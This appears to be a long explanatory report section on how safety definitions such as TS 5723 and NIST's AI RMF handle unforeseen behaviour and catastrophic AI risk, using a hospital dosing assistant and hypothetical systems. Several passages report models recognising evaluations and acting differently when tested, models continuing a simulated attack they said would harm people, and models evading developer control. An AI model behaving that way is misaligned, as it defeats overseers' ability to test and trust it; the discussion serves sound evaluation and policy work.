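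Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the apparent improvement from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to raise the possibility that researchers were testing their conduct than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because the model usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

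What a model says it would do can differ from what it does, so evaluators also need to observe its behaviour. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the original incident in a simulation, six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. Similarly, an assistant could answer every question about a hospital's dosing policy correctly and then ignore the policy on a busy ward.

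Suppose the model recognises 98.9 per cent of the vendor's 45,000 clean cases as tests. In the worst case, its behaviour in those cases is no evidence of how it will behave on the ward, so the 3/n rule can be applied only to the remaining 495. The upper bound is then one dangerous dose in 165, instead of one in 15,000.

If the vendor uses the hospital's own recent records and the model judges only 5.38 per cent of them to be tests, about 42,600 cases remain and the bound is one in 14,200, almost as good as the original. The worst case is probably too pessimistic for a simple dosing task, but the better bound is another good reason to take test cases from real records. The hospital could also run the assistant silently on live requests while doctors work out the doses themselves, so that the test inputs would be the same as in use.

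This solution works less well for dangerous tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models may inevitably recognise some tests, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it gets such a task, however realistic the details.

### Whether the definition copes

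On one view, the definition in TS 5723 can handle capabilities and behaviour that nobody specified because it refers to defined conditions. These can include the model version, the tools, the number of agents and what the agents share, and a safety claim lapses when any of them changes. A vendor that adds a tool for ordering blood tests has to accept that the old claim ends when it adds the tool, and test the new system before making another claim. It doesn't have to predict what the assistant will do once it can order blood tests.

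The opposing view is that nobody can write conditions for behaviour that nobody foresaw. A careful hospital might specify the number of agents, but it would probably not think to list the sentence about accepted work that Vaid found so important. When someone discovers a capability late, none of the listed conditions has changed, so the claim does not lapse. Even if it did lapse, that would protect the vendor's reputation more than the patients, who would keep getting doses from the system until somebody switched it off.

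The second view is right about evidence but not about the definition. The words "does not" cover unforeseen dangers as well as expected ones. If the assistant endangers a patient under the defined conditions in a way nobody imagined, the claim that it is safe was false, and the vendor can't defend that claim by saying the danger was unforeseeable.

The hospital can guard against behaviour it hasn't foreseen by listing the few things the system may do and blocking everything else. If the dosing assistant can only return a number or decline, any dose it returns still has to pass the maximum-dose rule and the pharmacist's check, whatever else its model could do. The remaining danger is a wrong number, which ordinary tests can measure.

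This approach stops working as the list of permitted actions grows. An agent that can write programs, use the internet and work with other agents can combine those abilities in more ways than anyone could test. For such a system, the second view is correct in practice, and adding more conditions won't change that. The same difficulty strengthens Khlaaf's case against calling a general-purpose model safe as a whole.

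NIST says organisations will manage risk better by "identifying and tracking emergent risks and considering techniques for measuring them". It also warns that some risks may be latent at first and grow as a system adapts, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. NIST adds that a risk isn't necessarily high or low because an organisation can't measure it. A vendor therefore shouldn't present its inability to measure a risk as reassurance.

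The advice doesn't include a method. In a 2022 comment on the framework's second draft, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, praised NIST for recognising "the inadequacy of current methods for measuring, quantifying, and managing risks from AI". The group said the methods were inadequate because the behaviour of many AI systems is hard to predict. It also asked NIST to update the framework at least once every 12 months because AI capabilities were advancing quickly.

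Measurement has improved since then, as the forecasts of misbehaviour show, but models that recognise when they are being tested have made the results harder to interpret. The comment still holds for general-purpose agents. The problem is smaller for a system with a short list of permitted actions, because testers can count its errors.

For the dosing assistant, tracking could mean having new testers attack the unchanged version every three months with the latest prompting methods. The contract could also require the vendor to report within a day any capability another customer discovers. The committee should decide in advance which discoveries would require suspending the assistant, much as some developers set capability thresholds for their most powerful models. For example, if the assistant is found to answer questions typed into the drug-name field, it should stop proposing doses until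 the vendor has blocked that use and tested the fix.

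## Applying the definition to catastrophic risk

The definition in TS 5723 covers *catastrophic risk*, the risk of harm on a very large scale, because a system that caused mass deaths would endanger human life. It suits the dosing assistant, which has one purpose and endangers one patient at a time, but works less well for systems that could kill thousands of people at once.

### One death and a million deaths

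The definition takes no account of scale, so one injured patient and a million deaths are both danger states. Suppose two systems are both safe under their defined conditions, but can kill people outside them:

| | Chance of a fatal event in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| System B | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

B is 1,000 times as dangerous as A in expected deaths, yet their developers can make the same claim of safety. Setting a limit on the probability of a danger state would make this problem worse. If the limit were one in 10,000 a year across all uses, A would fail and B would pass.

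Their track records would be just as misleading. Over 30 years, A has a 26 per cent chance of killing someone, and B has a 0.03 per cent chance. An inspector who compared their histories would almost always prefer B.

By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300,000 system-years without a disaster to show that B's rate is no higher than one in 100,000. A century without a disaster from a single system would show only that the yearly chance is below about 3 per cent. A thousand copies could accumulate that many system-years in 300 years, but copies of one model share its faults, so their records are not independent.

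The definition of risk in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* includes the size of the consequences, so it can distinguish B from A. The section on safety is less helpful, because it gives top priority to risks of serious injury or death, and both systems pose such risks. The US military's severity scale has the same limitation, since a single death already counts as Catastrophic.

Some regulators of dangerous industries use a limit that falls as the number of deaths rises. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive called an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. For exactly 50 deaths, that is 0.01 expected deaths a year. Keeping that figure constant gives these limits for larger accidents:

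| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance | System-years without an accident needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

System B exceeds the limit in the last row by a factor of 1,000. Dutch guidance for chemical plants is stricter about large accidents, lowering the limit by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths.

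Nobody can confirm such rates by waiting for accidents, so engineers break an accident down into steps they can measure separately. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a single trick defeats all three one time in 10,000, the true rate is about 100 times higher. The calculation therefore depends on evidence that the safeguards fail independently, which is hard to get if they all rely on the same AI model.

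### Users who look for gaps

Hospital staff mostly leave the defined conditions by mistake, but malicious users deliberately look for conditions that nobody tested.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. Someone who tries once has a one in 10,000 chance of getting help. A group that automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting help at least once, and if it succeeds, it can share the wording that worked. An average over all users would hide this risk because hardly any users try to get such help.

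NIST mentions misuse under "secure and resilient" rather than "safe", so a developer could report on safety without considering attackers. That would be a mistake, because a weapon endangers life regardless of which heading NIST puts misuse under. An "upstream" claim that covers every user and every request is better. The defined conditions then include attacks, but testers have to be as persistent as the attackers.

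If anyone can download the model, users can remove its safeguards with further training, so the claim that it is safe has to hold without those safeguards.

### Harm from many systems together

Every system can meet its own safety claim while all of them together cause a disaster. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, draw on work by Mallah and the Future of Life Institute to list several ways in which this and other large-scale harm can develop:

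- **Accumulated risk:** small harms add up to a major one.
- **Accrued risk:** an event that is unlikely in any one year becomes likely over a longer period.
- **Correlated risk:** many copies or users of a system make the same bad decision.
- **Latent risk:** harm appears only after release, with new uses or greater capabilities.
- **Compounding risk:** harm occurs only in combination with another problem or an unusual condition.

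Accumulated risk matters for system B. If 1,000 developers each ran an independent system like it, each could truthfully report an annual risk of one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one of them would cause a million deaths would be about 1 per cent a year and 26 per cent over 30 years.

Correlated risk would matter if 500 hospitals used the same dosing assistant. Together they would make a million requests a day, so at the committee's limit they could expect one dangerous order a day. If the errors were independent, doctors would deal with them one at a time. But suppose a faulty update once every 1,000 days caused all the errors, producing 1,000 dangerous orders in one day. Each hospital would still average one dangerous order every 500 days, exactly the limit, but the country would have a major disaster.

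The vendor can reduce this danger by updating five hospitals first and waiting a week. If staff find the fault in that time, it would cause about ten dangerous orders a day instead of 1,000. A hospital should ask how many other hospitals use the same version and whether they all update at once.

The definition is harder to apply to accumulated harm. Suppose the assistants recommend slightly more antibiotics than necessary, though never enough to injure a patient. Resistant bacteria could then spread across the country, even though no single assistant raised the risk much. On any reasonable reading of "lead to", each assistant would still be safe.

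In principle, the system S in the safety claim could be all 500 assistants together. But no hospital or vendor controls them all or has a reason to make that claim, so a public health agency would have to examine the combined effect. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the profile on generative AI, covers such risks at the "ecosystem level". One of its examples is an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and become vulnerable to the same failures.

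### Danger before release

A model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it. A thief could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could cause damage during a test, as in the Hugging Face incident. If the defined conditions cover only deployment, the claim that the model is safe is vacuously true before then, because none of the conditions applies yet.

The developer can solve this by treating training, testing and internal use as forms of operation, each with its own written conditions. These would cover who has access to the model, which networks and tools it can reach, how many copies run at once and who monitors them. As with the hospital's list, the claim has to include any condition that the model itself could break.

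A model also changes during training, so evidence about an earlier version may not apply to the current one. If a developer tests for dangerous capabilities every four weeks and one appears the day after a test, staff could work with the model for almost four weeks without knowing it has that capability. The precautions therefore have to be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the last one tested.

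Barrett and colleagues recommend looking for possible misuse at every stage, from planning to decommissioning, and repeating the assessment at least once a year. A year is much too long between assessments of a frontier model. In its generative AI profile, NIST suggests that developers write a test plan before developing a highly capable model. This would at least settle in advance who must respond to a bad result.

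### NIST's instruction to stop

Outside its section on safety, the AI RMF has a stronger rule for catastrophic risk. Where "catastrophic risks are present", NIST says development and deployment should stop "in a safe manner". Because the rule applies to development, it also covers the period before release, which a claim about deployment leaves out.

However, NIST does not specify how to tell whether a catastrophic risk is "present". The word could mean at least three things:

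- There is some chance of a catastrophe, however small. This would stop almost all work on the most capable models.
- The chance is above a limit, which NIST leaves to the organisation.
- The model has a dangerous capability and adequate safeguards are missing. This is the easiest reading to apply, but someone has to decide which capabilities and safeguards count.

NIST also changed the wording before publication. The August 2022 draft applied the rule to "some cases" where a system presents "the highest risk", and called for work to stop until the organisation had sufficiently "mitigated" the risks. The final text refers to "unacceptable" risks and to managing them. An organisation can manage a risk by monitoring it or buying insurance, so the final wording may be easier to satisfy.

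The qualification "in a safe manner" is useful because stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. If 500 hospitals switched off their AI assistants at once, patients would have to wait for their doses. When a developer stops work on a dangerous model, someone could still steal the model file, so the developer has to keep guarding it or delete it.

### Guidance for catastrophic risks

While NIST was still drafting the framework, several groups wanted it to address catastrophic risk more fully. Chaudhari, in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, warned that the US and China might race to deploy AI weapons without taking precautions. Barrett and colleagues wrote their guidance because they expected NIST to lack the resources for detailed advice on catastrophes. They observed that NIST had so far treated such risks more as a challenge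 for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance.

Barrett and colleagues started from an existing NIST scale for rating threats to information systems, which runs from "very low" to "very high" impact. They kept its categories almost unchanged and added factors that could lead to a catastrophe for society:

- failures that could affect several essential services at once
- bias that affects a large part of the population
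- many possible high-impact uses or misuses beyond the original purpose
- a model's ability to help improve the most advanced AI systems
- goals that leave out something important, such as a measure of short-term success that conflicts with long-term aims

They also tell assessors not to ignore a scenario just because it is unlikely or because nobody can measure it yet. This is good advice for system B, which an assessor might otherwise dismiss as too unlikely to matter. But their scale only partly accounts for how many people are harmed. An event that kills one patient can rate "high", and "very high" requires only multiple severe effects, so an accident that kills ten people could get the same rating as one that kills a million.

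The direct successor is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It adds harmful manipulation or deception of people, and loss of understanding and control of a system, to the factors that could lead to catastrophe. It also tells developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead. For models that might have unknown capabilities, it recommends a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold.

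One of its examples is an AI agent that is capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of not following human intentions. If nobody can adequately prevent or detect this, the developer should not build or deploy the agent. This test is much more usable than asking whether a catastrophic risk is "present".

Barrett and colleagues want the thresholds to prevent inadequately mitigated risks with a "substantial probability" of catastrophe, but they do not define "substantial." Few people would use that word for system B's one-in-100,000 chance, so the system might pass despite its ten expected deaths a year. A developer can avoid this by setting a lower probability threshold for catastrophes that would kill more people.

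Researchers at the same Berkeley centre have since written a separate profile for AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile argues that model-focused approaches can't adequately handle systems that make decisions and pursue goals on their own.

NIST's profile on generative AI links chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the characteristic "safe", which makes it harder for a developer to treat them as only the security team's concern. NIST also suggests planning how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The profile changes the framework's description of unacceptable risk, replacing catastrophic risks that "are present" with large-scale risks that "could occur". Read literally, the new wording would cover nearly every widely used model.

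NIST deliberately limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. In 2024, the profile cited research that found language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine. A year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards for high biological capability switched on. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it no longer wanted to assume that the model couldn't.

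*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), a separate 2025 draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, covers deliberate misuse in more detail. It sets out seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it. The draft focuses on *marginal risk*, the risk that the model adds to what attackers could already do. Suppose a group's chance of building a working weapon is one in 100,000 without the model and three in 100,000 with it. The marginal risk is two in 100,000, which would still mean 20 more expected deaths if the weapon killed a million people.

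These numbers are very difficult to estimate because, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out, misuse depends on the attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences as well as on the model. A realistic test could also be dangerous or unethical, since nobody should make a weapon to find out whether the instructions work. The draft covers only misuse, so it would not apply to accidents such as the faulty update in 500 hospitals.

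AI 800-1 is still a draft. NIST says more than 70 experts commented on the first version, from July 2024. The comment period for the second ended in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the comments as being processed in December 2025. No final version seems to have appeared since.

### Thresholds set by developers and lawmakers

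Several developers have set their own *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. In doing so, they are trying to define what makes a model dangerous before anyone knows how people will use it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two main levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's framework has similar "critical capability levels", and in September 2025 the company extended some of its safety reviews to large-scale internal use.

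These thresholds address danger directly, before a model is released. But crossing one shows only that the model might help cause a disaster, not how likely that disaster is. Testers can also miss a capability, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested.

Developers can change the thresholds too. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's own model would be no less dangerous in that case, although the adjustment may be understandable commercially. Anyone who relies on a developer's framework needs to know which version is current and what changed.

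The EU AI Act uses the term *systemic risk* for risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk can be to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the term covers much more than mass deaths. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

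Developers that sign the part of the code on safety and security agree to define measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin. They also agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles NIST's instruction to stop, but the code adds a procedure for deciding when it applies. Developers still choose the tiers themselves, although the EU's AI Office can question their choices.

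California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes numbers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
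- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The law covers a model's development, storage, use and deployment, so it applies before release. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks, including their thresholds. But a faulty update to the dosing assistant that killed 60 patients would not fit any item on the list. Nor would the slow spread of resistant bacteria, which is not a single incident.

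The numbers in these documents differ widely, and only the older industrial limit includes a probability:

| Source | Size of harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 | "catastrophic", without a number | none |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | none |
| EU code of practice | no single number | developers set their own criteria |
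| California, SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | none, but the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| UK Health and Safety Executive, 2001 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |

The probabilities are missing for a good reason. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on attackers who use AI to make weapons. A precise limit could give a false impression of accuracy, but without one, two developers can use the same words and accept risks that differ by a factor of 1,000.

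### Whether catastrophe needs its own concepts

Researchers in system safety generally think that established methods can be extended to AI. Khlaaf, for example, proposes borrowing the concept of an operational design domain from cars. STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, starts with unacceptable losses and works back to the decisions by people or software that could cause them. A loss can be one death or a million, so the method works at any scale.

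Khlaaf and Myers West also point out that early risk analyses of nuclear systems led to limits that engineers still use for safety-critical and military technology. They argue that AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have replaced these established methods with vaguer ones, and that this makes it easier to deploy military AI with weaker safeguards.

The main difficulty with this approach is that a general-purpose model has no defined use to analyze. An analyst can still start from an unacceptable loss, such as an engineered pandemic, and list the ways the model might contribute to it. But showing that the list is complete is much harder than it would be for a chemical plant.

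Others therefore want concepts and limits specifically for catastrophic AI risk. Barrett and colleagues argue that advanced general-purpose systems have qualitatively different properties, such as unexpected capabilities and uses in many sectors at once. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* (Tech Policy Press), members of the Berkeley team call for standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, and want governments to make those standards mandatory. The first change the Center for AI Policy requests in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) concerns risk thresholds.

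The Center for AI Policy also wants guidance on models that pursue the wrong goals, a problem that its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* calls as important as misuse. A traditional analysis can include a component that does the wrong thing, but engineers rarely have to consider one that behaves well because it recognises that it is being inspected.

Critics such as Khlaaf and Myers West can reply that new terms often lack an agreed method or limit. "Critical capability", for example, is less informative than a frequency that an outsider can check. The Berkeley guidance also weakens the case for a completely new approach, because it mostly adds to NIST's existing scale and framework.

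A third group objects to the focus on catastrophe itself. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training powerful AI models. They argued that the letter distracted from harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased and false material. A regulator that spends its time and money on imagined disasters has less of both for people who lose benefits because of a faulty algorithm.

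There is some evidence against the claim about attention. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had participants read different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. The experiments measured only public concern, so they can't show whether a focus on catastrophic risks draws funding or legislation away from immediate harms.

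Barrett and colleagues also reject a sharp division between the two kinds of harm. They point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe, and that disasters often affect disadvantaged people most. Their argument is convincing for correlated errors, such as those from one biased model used in hundreds of hospitals, but less so for engineered weapons, because assessing that risk takes different experts and tests than assessing a biased hiring tool.

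The case for extending established methods is the strongest overall, provided that the acceptable probability of harm falls as the possible number of deaths rises, and that the analysis begins before the model has a defined use. Capability thresholds can help identify which models need closer analysis at that early stage, but they can't replace the analysis.

The effort should also depend on the system. The dosing assistant's committee needs to know what would happen if the same update failed in 500 hospitals at once, but it doesn't need to consider engineered pandemics. The developer of the underlying model has to consider both risks.
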